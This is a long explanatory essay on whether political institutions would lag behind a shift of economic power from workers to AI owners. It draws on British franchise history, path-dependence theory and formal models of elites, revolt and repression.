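# Institutional Lag When Economic Power Passes to the Owners of AI

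## Why past delays may not be a guide

Institutional lag is the time between a shift in economic power and the matching change in political institutions. Institutions here are lasting rules or bodies, such as voting rights, courts or a tax code, that shape who may decide what. Economic power has passed from one group to another many times, and the rules about who governs have usually changed decades later. Some writers now expect another such shift, from people who live by their work to AI owners, meaning the people, firms or states that control advanced AI systems and the computing power they run on. If politics lagged behind this shift too, citizens would keep their votes and rights for some time after the economy stopped depending on their work.

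The delays in earlier cases arose while rulers and owners still needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, serve in the military and obey, and may not arise without that need. It gave citizens leverage, which is the harm they can do to rulers or owners by withholding cooperation, for example by striking or refusing to enlist. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an online forum, traces the modern strength of this leverage to industrialisation, which brought workers together in cities and large workplaces, and to states that came to rely on broad taxation and on citizens' readiness to fight.

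De jure power is power that the rules assign, such as a vote or an office. It can lag behind de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation, regardless of the rules. A Manchester mill owner in 1820 had a good deal of de facto power, but Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, so the lag kept a rising group out. With AI, voters would hold the de jure power, and the lag would protect them.

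Institutional lag is about who controls the government, which makes it a different problem from slow regulation. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots that run on general AI models, is about how well a government copes with disruption when its institutions fail to adjust as fast as production changes. A ministry could respond promptly to job losses even while voters were losing control of it.

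### The British landowners

In Britain, industry overtook farming as an employer in the second half of the eighteenth century. *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) puts agriculture at 36.0 per cent of the labour force in 1759 and industry at 34.7 per cent. By 1801 agriculture had fallen to 30.8 per cent and industry had risen to 37.3, and by 1851 the shares were 23.5 and 45.7. The figures are based on contemporaries' tables of occupations and, for 1851, the census.

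Until their decline began around 1880, British landowners still held a solid majority in the House of Commons, made up almost the entire House of Lords and dominated the Cabinet, according to the London Review of Books' review of *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, David Cannadine's history of the class. Few men with new industrial fortunes became peers, either. Rubinstein (1995), in *The British Aristocracy in Modern Times and Its Influence on British Policy*, counted perhaps 400 to 500 new peerages in the century after 1780. Excluding the Lord Chancellors, who were lawyers, no more than about 20 went to men with middle-class fortunes. The first manufacturer among them, the cotton master Edward Strutt, received his only in 1856.

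The vote spread slowly as well. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) gives the share of adult men who could vote as 11.8 per cent before the 1832 reform, 17.4 per cent after it, 33 per cent in 1867 and about 55 per cent in 1884. All men gained the vote in 1918, and women gained it on equal terms in 1928.

The delay was something like 80 to 120 years, counting from the change in employment to the landowners' decline, but this figure depends heavily on how one defines economic power. If it means value of output, Broadberry and colleagues put industry ahead of agriculture by 1700, which would make the delay longer. If it means private wealth, the delay nearly disappears, since, as Rubinstein points out, the great landowners stayed among the richest men in Britain until the First World War. Many of them mined coal on their estates or built docks, railways and streets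 there. So part of the apparent political delay may just reflect an old elite that had invested in the new economy or happened to own land it needed. People whose economic power consists of their labour have no such assets, which is one reason to be careful about applying the British figure to AI.

The other reason is that British industrialists needed workers for their mills, and the British state needed soldiers and taxpayers. Basu and colleagues find that the First World War, which arguably made it harder to deny men the vote, led previously reluctant MPs, mostly Conservatives, to support universal male suffrage. The old rules slowly changed in favor of people the state could not do without.

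### Four brakes

Four forces may explain why political rules outlast the distribution of wealth in which they arose. Each seems to depend partly on people being needed.

Legitimacy is the belief, among citizens, officials or rulers themselves, that a rule or ruler deserves obedience. It slows change because clerks, judges and soldiers refuse to cooperate with a newcomer who ignores an accepted rule. Their refusal hinders the newcomer much less once software can do the clerks' work and machines can do the soldiers' work. Generational turnover also slows change, because people tend to keep the political outlook of their youth and hold offices for decades, so reformers may have to wait for an institution's defenders to retire. Reformers would not have to wait if AI systems could fill those offices.

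Divisions among elites slow change when rival groups block one another's plans and seek allies among ordinary citizens. Citizens are useful allies while they can provide labour, money or fighters, but rivals who need none of these may prefer to settle matters among themselves. The balance of coercive and taxing power slows change because a group that wants new rules must first overcome, or buy off, whoever supplies the state with force and revenue. When the general population supplies both, it is hard to exclude. Autonomous weapons and a treasury that depends on a few AI firms would make excluding it easier.

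The British record illustrates how hard it is to separate these forces. Basu and colleagues used 300 parliamentary votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to have the vote. For each proposal, they put the dividing line halfway between the existing franchise and the proposed one. In 1839, for instance, about 19.4 per cent of men had the vote and a petition asked for practically all men to have it (99 per cent in the calculation), so an MP who voted for the petition counts as wanting more than 59.2 per cent. From the 1840s to the 1910s, the gap between Liberals and Conservatives exceeded 50 percentage points, all else equal. This division among elites helped extend the franchise as well as hold it back, because Liberals expected the new voters to support them. The effect of generational turnover is even harder to isolate in these data. The method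 assumes that an MP's preference never changes over a career, so any estimated drift in Parliament must come from new members and is not evidence that turnover caused the reforms.

### Garfinkel's valley

*Is democracy a fad?*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2021), is the best-known short argument that automation would undo the conditions for democracy. It starts from a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites dislike democracy because it gives power to people who may tax or dispossess them. Elites accept democracy when voters become less of a threat to them or when refusing becomes riskier.

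On his account, industrialisation did both. Pre-industrial elites held their wealth in land, which is easy to divide and impossible to move, and the people who worked it had good reason to want it divided. A factory loses much of its value if it is split up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Incomes also tended to be less polarised in industrial societies, and some redistribution began to pay for itself from the owners' point of view, since tax-funded schools gave them better workers. Meanwhile, refusing reform became riskier. City crowds could organise more easily than scattered farmers, mass armies armed commoners and relied on military service that they could withhold, and unrest in one part of a long supply chain damaged all the others.

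Full automation would reverse each of these conditions. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, neither strikes nor resistance to conscription would threaten anyone. If machines can also put down protests, elites would have less reason to fear revolt. They would also have more to lose from elections. Most people might live on welfare payments while a minority lived on investments, and voters could demand radical redistribution knowing that it would disrupt little and that wealth no longer had any visible connection with merit. Owners would get no return from educating the public. Garfinkel describes the period between industrialisation and widespread automation as a valley where democracy can flourish, with ground on either side where it hardly grows.

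In support, he notes that states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all of them were dictatorships. The democratic trend is about two hundred years old, and trends of that age have reversed before, as democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe did. He estimated a roughly four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live under proper democracy a thousand years from now, if people still exist and largely govern themselves.

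A reader of the essay objected that this relied too heavily on the word "often". Many social trends may have reversed after two centuries, but without a count of those that did not, the examples would be compatible with a reversal rate of 5 per cent. Garfinkel mentions Christianity and Islam as trends that lasted. The reader suggested staying closer to even odds until somebody had checked. Garfinkel liked the idea of a rough database of past trends, though he noted that records of older periods may leave out the short-lived ones. He also said that he had not rigorously thought through the four-in-five figure. The objection seems right, but it weakens only the forecast from history, not the argument about incentives.

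In another comment in the same discussion, a reader said that even if automation removed the reasons for democracy, attachment to the status quo might preserve it for a while, since countries are slow to converge on whatever political system suits them best. Parliamentary and presidential systems have coexisted for a long time, and so have North and South Korea. Garfinkel agreed that the length of the period and the gradualness of the transition probably matter a great deal. His argument covers which way elites would come to lean, but not how fast. The examples of slow convergence all come from states that depended on their people, including North Korea, so they can't show whether change would still be slow without that dependence.

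### What a review of the theories found

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, covered similar ground more systematically. He grouped explanations of democracy from political science, economics, international relations and security studies, examined the evidence for each group, and used forecasts about automation to judge which factors would last. In his account, the reasons democracies arose included economic growth with rising equality, the need for mass armies and for taxes to pay for wars, and the growing value of an educated workforce. They then survived, he argued, because they tended to do better economically, to win wars, and to process information and adapt well in a crisis.

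He concluded that large-scale automation gives cause for concern about all six supports, and he thought two routes to decline were most plausible. In the economic one, inequality makes redistribution more expensive for elites just as they stop needing workers. In the military one, automated forces free rulers from conscription and make repression cheaper. He also found that some supports might survive. Rulers might still need citizens' taxes for their wars, and autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state, which would give governments a reason to keep appeasing the public.

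The supporting evidence is uneven. On innovation, von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less inventive, and other studies that found no such link. He also doubts that fear of revolt drove the rise of democracy, largely because heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. If he is right, part of Garfinkel's argument loses support, as do the models of concession and revolt behind it. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of how much rulers fear a citywide strike, and von Knebel himself cites Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which reform in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany was an attempt to head off unrest.

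A review of theories can identify which supports are weakening, but it can't measure how many years elections would outlast the loss of one support or of all six. The closest thing to a rate that von Knebel reports is a 2021 finding by Boese and colleagues that only about one in five democracies avoids breakdown once it has begun to slide towards autocracy. Those countries still ran on their citizens' work, which suggests that even a strong need for people does not guarantee a long delay.

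### How far the premise holds in 2026

In late 2026, production, armies and tax offices still need human labour. Investment in AI has become large enough to show up in American growth, but *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* adds that this does not make workers economically irrelevant. Von Knebel notes that AI development still depends on scarce engineers, but adds that a country can have enough of them without educating everybody to a high level.

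People usually judge the progress of automation by employment, by labour's share of income (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital), or by how many firms use AI. Each can mislead about workers' leverage. Employment may hold up for a long time while workers' position gets worse. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parliaments discuss AI and work, describes workers under algorithmic monitoring, workers whose professional judgement a model has displaced, and workers whose output competes on price with an automated alternative. All of them have lost economic power well before any unemployment. Labour's share has been drifting down worldwide, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A count of firms that use AI doesn't distinguish a company that gives its staff a chatbot from one that has replaced its staff with AI.

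A better test, though harder to run, would be how much a country would lose if its people stopped working. In 2026 most production would stop. The question about institutional lag is therefore conditional: would political institutions still change late if production came to depend mainly on AI systems and their owners?

It is also unclear whether the delay would help citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to worries about political disempowerment, including the argument that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, by predicting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep that legal power, but a parliament might be unable to enforce a law against firms on which its revenue, its administration and perhaps its army had come to depend. In Britain, some hereditary peers kept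 their right to sit in Parliament for generations after the landed class had become politically marginal, until it was removed by the Hereditary Peers Bill, which History Today discussed as the possible end of an aristocratic element in the constitution. Even a short delay could matter a lot, though, if voters used it to tax AI owners or acquire a stake in what they own.

All the evidence on both questions is indirect, because no society has yet stopped needing most of its people. Oil states come close, since their revenue depends little on most people's work, but they still need workers and guards. Surveys can record how people feel about a rule today, when breaking it still has consequences, and studies of generations follow officials whom software could not yet replace. Data on who owns AI describe an industry that still sells to people with wages. Formal models can remove the need for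 labour, but they have to assume how rulers would then behave. Even if several of these sources agreed, it might be only because they all come from a world in which people are needed.

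## Theories of why institutions resist change

The four brakes described above slow change because somebody defends the old rule or has to agree to the new one. Economists and political scientists have also studied another kind of inertia, in which a rule lasts because replacing it would be expensive or because nobody expects others to abandon it. Some of this inertia has little to do with whether a state needs its people, so it might continue after the state stops needing them.

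### Path dependence

Path dependence is the tendency of earlier choices to make it harder to change course later. Writers use the term loosely. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* points out that it sometimes means only that the past influences the future, and sometimes means lock-in, where change has become impossible or unlikely. Ebbinghaus (2005) distinguishes two images that writers conflate under the term: a trail that becomes entrenched as people keep using it, and a fork in the road, where one choice limits later choices.

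The political scientist Paul Pierson gives the most influential account of path dependence in politics. His *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) limits the term to processes with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrates them with the Pólya urn, a mathematical model he takes from the economist Brian Arthur.

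The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give.

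That first draw moved the share of red from 50 to 67 per cent. Suppose the urn later holds 80 red balls and 20 black. Drawing a black ball now lowers the share of red only to 79.2 per cent, so the mixture settles down. From the original two balls, every final share of red is equally likely. But after a single red draw, red has a three in four chance of holding the majority in the long run, and after three red draws the chance is 15 in 16. Reversal also gets harder, since restoring the balance takes one extra black ball after the first draw but 60 when the urn holds 80 red and 20 black.

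The urn is only a rough model of politics. It has no actors who want a particular color to win, and it can settle on any mix of colors, whereas Pierson suspects that many social processes have just two stable outcomes. The rule linking each draw to earlier ones also never changes. In real institutions, that link consists largely of costs, which technology can change.

Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns in technology. The economist Douglass North later argued that all four apply to institutions:

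- Set-up costs: a tax office needs registers and trained inspectors before it collects anything, so a government that has one has good reason to keep using it.
- Learning: people get better at using a complex system over time, and a lawyer with twenty years' experience of one legal code would lose much of that advantage under another.
- Coordination: a rule becomes more useful as others adopt it. A standard contract is worth more if every court reads it the same way.
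- Expectations: people back the option that they expect to win, which helps it win. An officer who expects his colleagues to obey an elected government has a reason to obey it too.

North thought the effect was strongest in sets of institutions that fit together. He observed that people will invest in becoming good pirates if the rules reward piracy.

### What politics adds

Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than the economy. Political success usually depends on many people acting together, which is hard to organise but tends to last once organised. As evidence he cited the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who found 58 American voluntary associations since the 1830s that had enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (half that for associations open to one sex). Of these, 26 were still above the threshold when she wrote.

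Political rules are compulsory, so a dissatisfied citizen can't switch to another supplier as a customer can. People who hold authority can change the rules to give themselves more of it, which turns a small initial advantage into a large one. Politics also has nothing like a price to show whether an institution is working or, when it isn't, which part is at fault.

The usual means of correcting a bad course are also weaker in politics than in markets. Parliaments rarely face competitors that could put them out of business. Politicians have short time horizons. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to use political capital on a Social Security shortfall expected around 2010. Those who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their opponents or themselves. Amending the United States Constitution, for example, normally requires the approval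 of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

Some economists have questioned whether harmful lock-in occurs. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that path dependence matters only if people could have chosen something better with what they knew at the time, and that markets make such mistakes rare. If a technology would pay off in the long run, investors can profit by supporting it early, and patents and capital markets help them do so. Critics also dispute that the losing technologies in the standard examples, such as the rivals of the QWERTY keyboard, were better.

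Pierson replied that even an unavoidable mistake helps explain why a society ended up where it did. He added that many benefits of a better path go to people other than the investor, and that nobody can patent a political institution or raise venture capital to build one, so no one can collect the gains from reform. This seems convincing for ordinary politics, where the gains are spread over millions of people. It is less convincing if a few AI owners would receive most of the gains from a new rule, since they would have the investor's motive that Pierson found missing. Institutional lag also does not require the old rule to be inefficient. Elections might be both locked in and good for citizens, and the question is whether they would stay locked in once powerful people wanted to end them.

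### Four accounts of persistence

Institutions also last for reasons other than cost. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) distinguishes four explanations, including a utilitarian and a functional one. In the utilitarian explanation, a parliament survives because people expect replacing it to cost more than it would gain them. In the functional explanation, it survives because it does something the wider system needs, such as settling disputes over taxation.

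*The Development of Political Institutions* (Ferrara 2022) describes the other two accounts as feedback loops. In the power account, an institution gives one group an advantage, which the group uses to expand the institution, and this strengthens the group further. For instance, a governing party might use its majority to widen parliament's powers. In the legitimation account, an early institution sets the standard of what is proper. People keep the institution because it meets that standard, and its survival reinforces their belief that it is proper.

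Each account implies a different way for an institution's persistence to end. Competition or learning can change whether an institution is worth keeping, a shock can remove the need it served, the group it favours can lose power, and beliefs can change. Pierson is especially wary of the functional account, because an institution may have arisen by accident or may have lost the advantage it once had. For example, parliaments now help to raise taxes, but this does not show that they would disappear if taxes came from elsewhere.

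### Slow change

Critics often say that all these theories explain stability but attribute change to wars, depressions and other outside shocks. Part of the reply is that a good explanation of stability also explains change. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) recount Kathleen Thelen's comparison of the dominant post-war parties in Sweden and Italy. The Swedish party depended on the success of its programme, and after losing an election it could recruit new people and compete again. The Italian party depended on patronage and practically collapsed once it lost and scandals exposed how it recruited.

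Institutions also often change without any shock. In *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) collected examples of such change and sorted them into types, four of which matter here.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because its surroundings have changed. Jacob Hacker showed that American social programmes survived attempts to cut them but covered a shrinking share of the risk that families faced. The federal minimum wage is a simpler case. It stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after 2009, and inflation lowered its value without a vote in Congress.

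Layering means adding new rules beside old ones until the institution as a whole works differently. From the 1970s, Congress added tax-favoured private retirement accounts alongside Social Security, and these gave better-off workers less reason to care about the public scheme. Conversion means redirecting an existing institution to a new purpose. Germany's craft law of 1897 was meant to strengthen independent artisans against the labour movement, but the apprenticeships it supported later became central to an industrial training system that trade unions helped to run.

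Displacement occurs when a subordinate set of rules gradually becomes the dominant one. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a short summary of the typology, gives the market liberalisation of the 1980s as the example. Liberal arrangements already existed in part, and governments then made them dominant.

### Institutions that undermine themselves

Greif and Laitin give a more formal answer to the same charge. In game theory, an institution is self-enforcing if each person does best by following it as long as the others do. Nobody then has a reason to deviate, so change seems to require an outside cause. To explain change without one, Greif and Laitin look at conditions that the institution itself slowly alters, such as wealth or the strength of rival groups. They call these conditions quasi-parameters, because they treat them as fixed when asking whether people will follow the rules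 today and as variable when asking about the long run.

An institution reinforces itself if it changes the conditions around it so that people would keep following it in a wider range of situations. It undermines itself if its effects narrow that range. In either case, people may behave the same way for a long time.

The main example compares medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading cities where powerful clans had agreed to cooperate. In Genoa, the two main clans kept the peace because each was strong enough to deter the other from attacking. Cooperation made the city richer and therefore more valuable to control, so the clans fortified their quarters and built up networks of clients. From 1154, a threat from the emperor Frederick Barbarossa kept them together. When civil wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war.

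In 1194 the Genoese hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers. They paid him at the end of his term. A clan that seized the city would have no reason to pay him, so he had good reason to stop any clan from trying. This kept the peace for a while, but the clans kept arming and the arrangement eventually collapsed.

Venetians expected all the clans to unite against any clan that tried to take over. They chose their head of state, the doge, through a long series of lotteries and committees, and shared offices widely. Clans gained little from arming themselves and became less important over time, which made the arrangement sturdier. The comparison is persuasive evidence for the mechanism, but two cities are too few to prove it. Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice probably began with less unequal clans and had a run of able leaders.

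Under Greif and Laitin's theory, democracy could weaken before anybody noticed. An economy's need for labour might be a quasi-parameter of democracy, if the wealth, schools and research that democratic governments support also help to produce automation. As automation reduced that need, elections would continue, but there would be fewer situations in which everybody respected the result. (Automation from abroad would be an ordinary outside change, with much the same effect.) Greif and Laitin expect such gradual erosion to become visible suddenly, typically in a crisis, so several quiet decades would be poor evidence that the institution was safe.

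### Which sources of inertia need people

Pierson, Mahoney, and Greif and Laitin wrote long before current AI systems existed. The table applies their mechanisms to an economy that depends mainly on AI, so its last column is inference, not their findings.

| Source of inertia | What it rests on | Likely effect of AI-based production |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | Human work to design and staff a replacement | AI could lower them |
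| Learning | Skills that people have built up under the old rules | AI could lower the cost of retraining or replacing them |
| Limited knowledge and attention | People's difficulty in noticing that conditions have changed | AI could reduce it, perhaps for owners first |
| Coordination and expectations | A few judges and commanders, or the whole population | Could last among the few; weaker among the many |
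| Parties, unions and other mass organisations | Large memberships that can withhold something | Weaker, except where votes still count |
| Formal barriers to change | A few legislators, judges and officials | Could last while these people stay independent |
| Power of those who benefit | Labour, votes, wealth or office, depending on the group | Weaker for groups that rely on labour |
| Usefulness to the wider system | The task that the institution performs | Weaker for rules that exist to recruit, train or tax workers |
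| Legitimation | Beliefs among citizens, officials or rulers | Uncertain |

Mass organisations such as unions depend most clearly on mass cooperation, and they may be hard to revive once they lose their bargaining power. Greif and Laitin cite research on France, where the state weakened local business associations as it directed more of the economy. When the left tried to rebuild the economy from below in the 1980s, it could find no collective business partner.

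Pensioners are a partial exception, since most do no paid work yet defend public pensions very effectively. Greif and Laitin observe that as populations age, the expected return from such a scheme falls while political support for it grows. So a group can protect an institution through votes alone. But pensioners vote in states that still depend on the working population, and it is unclear whether votes would have as much influence if nobody's labour mattered much.

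Formal barriers to change need far fewer people to maintain them. Thirteen state legislatures can block an amendment to the American Constitution, whatever the state of the labour market. Capoccia, a political scientist who studies gradual change, finds that the people in charge of an institution can delay or prevent reform by controlling its timing. This kind of inertia could survive full automation, but it would also be easier to overcome, since an AI owner trying to remove the barrier would have to win over or replace a few hundred people rather than a whole workforce.

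AI most directly affects the institutional inertia that comes from human limits. Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people keep to old behaviour after conditions change: they don't know all the relevant facts, have little attention to spare, and can't easily agree on what to do instead. A firm that used AI to track how much damage a strike could do would notice a fall in workers' leverage sooner than one that relied on habit. AI systems can also help draft new rules and do the work of officials who would otherwise need retraining.

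Pierson allows that governments can sometimes overcome this resistance by using their authority to make everybody change course at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. He considers this a modest case, because switching took few resources and the difficulty was mostly in getting people to move together. He argues that bigger changes are rare, partly because they take so many resources. If AI reduces the resources needed, bigger changes may become more common.

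AI can make reform only so much easier, because much of the difficulty lies in bargaining over who will lose, and there will still be losers. Citizens and legislators could also use AI to notice threats and draft protections. AI may also make institutions harder to change if a government builds its old rules into systems that few people know how to alter. On balance, the ordinary work of changing institutions seems likely to get easier, but how much easier, and for whom first, is an open question.

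### Why drift matters most

Inertia preserves the wording of a rule better than its effect. Suppose a strike today would stop 90 per cent of a company's output, but after some years of automation it would stop only 5 per cent. The legal right to strike would be unchanged. A historian who dated institutional change by the repeal of that right would record a very long lag, even though workers had already lost almost everything the right once gave them.

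Ferrara separates an institution's stability, meaning how well it can withstand threats to its survival, from its value, meaning how reliably it shapes behaviour, so an institution can survive and still decay. He also counts a large shift in an institution's consequences as fundamental change, even when the shift comes from a failure to modify the rules. By that standard, the lag in the strike example ends when the right to strike stops working.

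Drift is also hard to stop, because the barriers that prevent repeal also prevent updating. If AI owners can't amend a constitution, citizens can't easily amend it either, and the owners may be happy to leave it unchanged. This is one possible route to captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic rules serve an elite.

Some rights are more exposed than others when labour loses economic power. The right to strike works by withholding labour, and wage-based social insurance needs wages to fund it. A vote works as long as officials carry out the result, so it could keep its effect for longer. Voters could use it to update the other rules, but only while officials still carried out the results.

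Drift favored the old elite in Britain because Parliament left constituency boundaries largely unchanged as people moved to industrial towns such as Manchester. With AI, drift would tend to favor the new elite, because many of the rights it would make ineffective depend on work for their force.

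## Formal models of rulers, citizens and owners

The vote might keep its effect longer than the right to strike, but powerful people could take it away. Economists use formal models to study when this would happen. They specify what each group wants and can do, then work out each group's best choice given what the others choose. The results depend heavily on how the modeller assumes owners and workers would behave.

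### Why elites grant votes

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose framework Garfinkel borrowed, gave the best-known account in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and in their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). An elite that fears a revolt could prevent it by offering cheaper bread or higher wages. Giving people the vote costs the elite far more, because voters can tax it for decades.

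Their explanation is a commitment problem, meaning that the elite can't make a believable promise. Ordinary people can threaten a revolt only occasionally, when a crisis such as a lost war makes many of them angry and able to organise at the same time. The elite will promise a lot at such a moment, but people know it will have no reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. The vote is a better guarantee because it gives people a say over taxes in quiet years too.

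Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful revolt would be worth 30 to citizens over ten years, and that the elite offers them 4 a year not to revolt. If the elite kept its word, they would receive 40 and accept. But if they will be able to revolt in only two of the ten years, and expect payment only in those years, the offer is worth 8 and they revolt. With the vote, they could collect the 4 every year. If citizens could revolt in nine of the ten years, the promise would be worth 36, and the elite could prevent a revolt without extending the vote. On this account, the elite concedes democracy when the threat of revolt is serious but rare.

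It is less clear what keeps the vote in place after the threat has passed. A vote is a better guarantee than a promise only if it is harder to withdraw. An elite that wants to abolish elections has to organise a coup, which might fail or bring the crowds back. Even if the coup succeeded, another crisis would come sooner or later, and the elite would have to face people whose votes it had taken. If automation removed that prospect, as in Garfinkel's argument, the survival of elections would depend on how difficult and risky the coup itself was, and on other constraints such as legitimacy.

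### Buying back lost power

An elite may be able to get its way without abolishing elections. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006, published 2008) models an elite that loses de jure power and then spends money on de facto power to compensate. The model has a few landowners and many workers. In each period, every landowner decides how much to spend on things like lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries. The workers' own power is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how well so many people will organise, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The stronger side decides whether landowners may hold wages below the market level and whether the next period will be democratic.

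In the basic version, democracy does not change the chance of low wages. Each landowner spends on power until another pound would improve the odds of winning by only a pound's worth. Winning is worth the same under both regimes, so the landowners stop at the same odds. Suppose there are 20 landowners, each pound buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens 10 extra units. Each landowner then spends 50p more than under a dictatorship, and the combined £10 exactly offsets the citizens' extra power.

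Acemoglu and Robinson call it invariance when a country may switch between democracy and dictatorship many times while the odds of low wages stay the same. The landowners still prefer dictatorship, because they spend less money to get the same odds.

Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War ended slavery, planters tried to bring back gang labour and failed, but an economy of large plantations and cheap, poorly educated labour survived. Planters and their allies kept it going by disenfranchising black citizens, obstructing workers' mobility and using violence. Income per head fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s. Central parts of the system changed only in the 1960s. This lag ran in the opposite direction from the British one, since legal status changed first and economic rules took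 about a century to follow.

Exact invariance holds only if votes add a fixed amount to citizens' power and a pound buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a democracy that makes bribery and private violence less effective, and one whose reforms the elite cannot undo immediately. In both cases the elite recovers only part of the power it lost, so a country is more likely to be democratic tomorrow if it is a democracy today than if it is a dictatorship. They call this state dependence. If the elite won 70 per cent of the time under dictatorship but only 10 per cent of the time under democracy, a dictatorship would last 3.3 periods on average and a democracy 10.

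In the fullest version of the model, abolishing elections takes more power than getting favourable economic rules. If citizens have a power of 50 and ending democracy takes an extra 10, an elite with 55 can set wages but can't end democracy. The result is a captured democracy, which may last a long time. Landowners even keep wages low more often than they would under a dictatorship, because what they spend in a democracy also gives them a chance of ending it. This result depends on a technical assumption about how citizens' power varies, and without it the capture may be only partial. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that citizens value democracy for reasons other than wages. Without that assumption, citizens would not keep supporting it.

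Democracy can become permanent if votes are powerful enough. Suppose the citizens' own power is −3 when they are most disorganised, where a negative number means that landowners would win without spending anything. If votes add 5, the citizens' power never falls below 2. The first pound that a landowner spends is then wasted, and if each landowner expects the others to spend nothing, nobody spends. Smaller increases in the power of votes instead make democracy more expensive for landowners, who then spend more to avoid it and win more often. Even a large increase may not make democracy permanent, because landowners might still spend if they expect one another to.

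This way of making democracy permanent looks less secure if AI has only a few owners. In the model, a smaller elite spends more because each member keeps a larger share of the gains. A handful of owners could also agree to pay the first 2 units together. The landowners in the model want cheap labour, whereas owners of an automated economy would care more about low taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest making money less useful in politics, or reducing what the elite stands to gain, while extending political rights. The first could still work with AI owners. Their example of the second is better-paid work outside the estates, which would not help if nobody were hiring.

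### Tasks, wages and revolt

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) add automation to a model of this kind in *Automation and Repression*. Either a machine or a worker can do each of the economy's many tasks, and firms use whichever is cheaper. In a free market, machines do a share K/(K + L) of the tasks, where K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. Machines therefore do half the tasks when capital and labour are equal, and 90 per cent when there is nine times as much capital as labour. As capital grows relative to labour, wages don't fall, but they become small compared with the owners' income.

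As a group, owners would like more automation than the market produces, because it moves income from workers to them even when it reduces total output. In the simplest version of the formulas, with equal amounts of capital and labour, the market has machines do 50 per cent of the tasks, but owners earn the most when machines do 78 per cent. Moving from 50 to 78 per cent would cut output by about 16 per cent and wages by 63 per cent, and raise the owners' income by 32 per cent. No single firm could bring this about, but a government acting for all owners could, though the workers might then revolt.

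In the model, a randomly chosen group of workers has the chance to revolt. The revolt succeeds if the share who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. A worker who stays at home keeps the wage w whatever happens. A worker who joins gives up the wage and bears a cost c, but receives a reward b if the revolt succeeds. The reward is the satisfaction of having taken part, and it grows with the owners' income. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each worker sees a slightly inaccurate signal of it.

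Some workers will see a signal that leaves them undecided. Let p be the chance of success as an undecided worker sees it. Joining is worth p × b − c and staying at home is worth w, so p = (w + c)/b. This worker doesn't know whether other people's signals look more or less encouraging and, under the assumptions of the model, regards every turnout from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches a given level θ* is therefore 1 − θ*. Setting the two expressions for the chance of success equal gives:

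θ* = 1 − (w + c)/b

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the revolt succeeds if the regime is no stronger than θ*. Lower wages and higher rewards raise this threshold.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A regime with a strength below 0 falls even if nobody revolts, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everybody does. Every strength within the range is equally likely.

| | w | c | b | θ* | Range of regime strength | Chance of successful revolt |
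|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 2 | 40% |
| After automation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 2 | 52% |
| After automation, with repression | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 9.5 | 13% |

In the second row, for example, the part of the range at or below the threshold is 1.3 units long (from −0.5 to 0.8) and the whole range is 2.5, which gives 52 per cent. The wider range in the last row only illustrates repression. Acemoglu and colleagues instead set the chance of a successful revolt under repression at a fixed level, which they think of as low. The percentages depend a good deal on the range. On a range from 0 to 1, which they use for the rest of their analysis, the same fall in wages would raise the risk from 50 to 80 per cent.

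### Redistribution or repression

A government that acts for the owners can limit automation, redistribute income or repress workers. If it can only limit automation, it chooses the level that maximizes wages. This is because the regime's chance of survival is proportional to wages divided by the owners' income. The income owners can expect to keep is that chance multiplied by their income, so it is proportional to wages alone. Rulers have sometimes held back machines for a similar reason. Acemoglu and colleagues recount the story that Elizabeth I rejected William Lee's knitting machine because it would put her poor subjects out of work.

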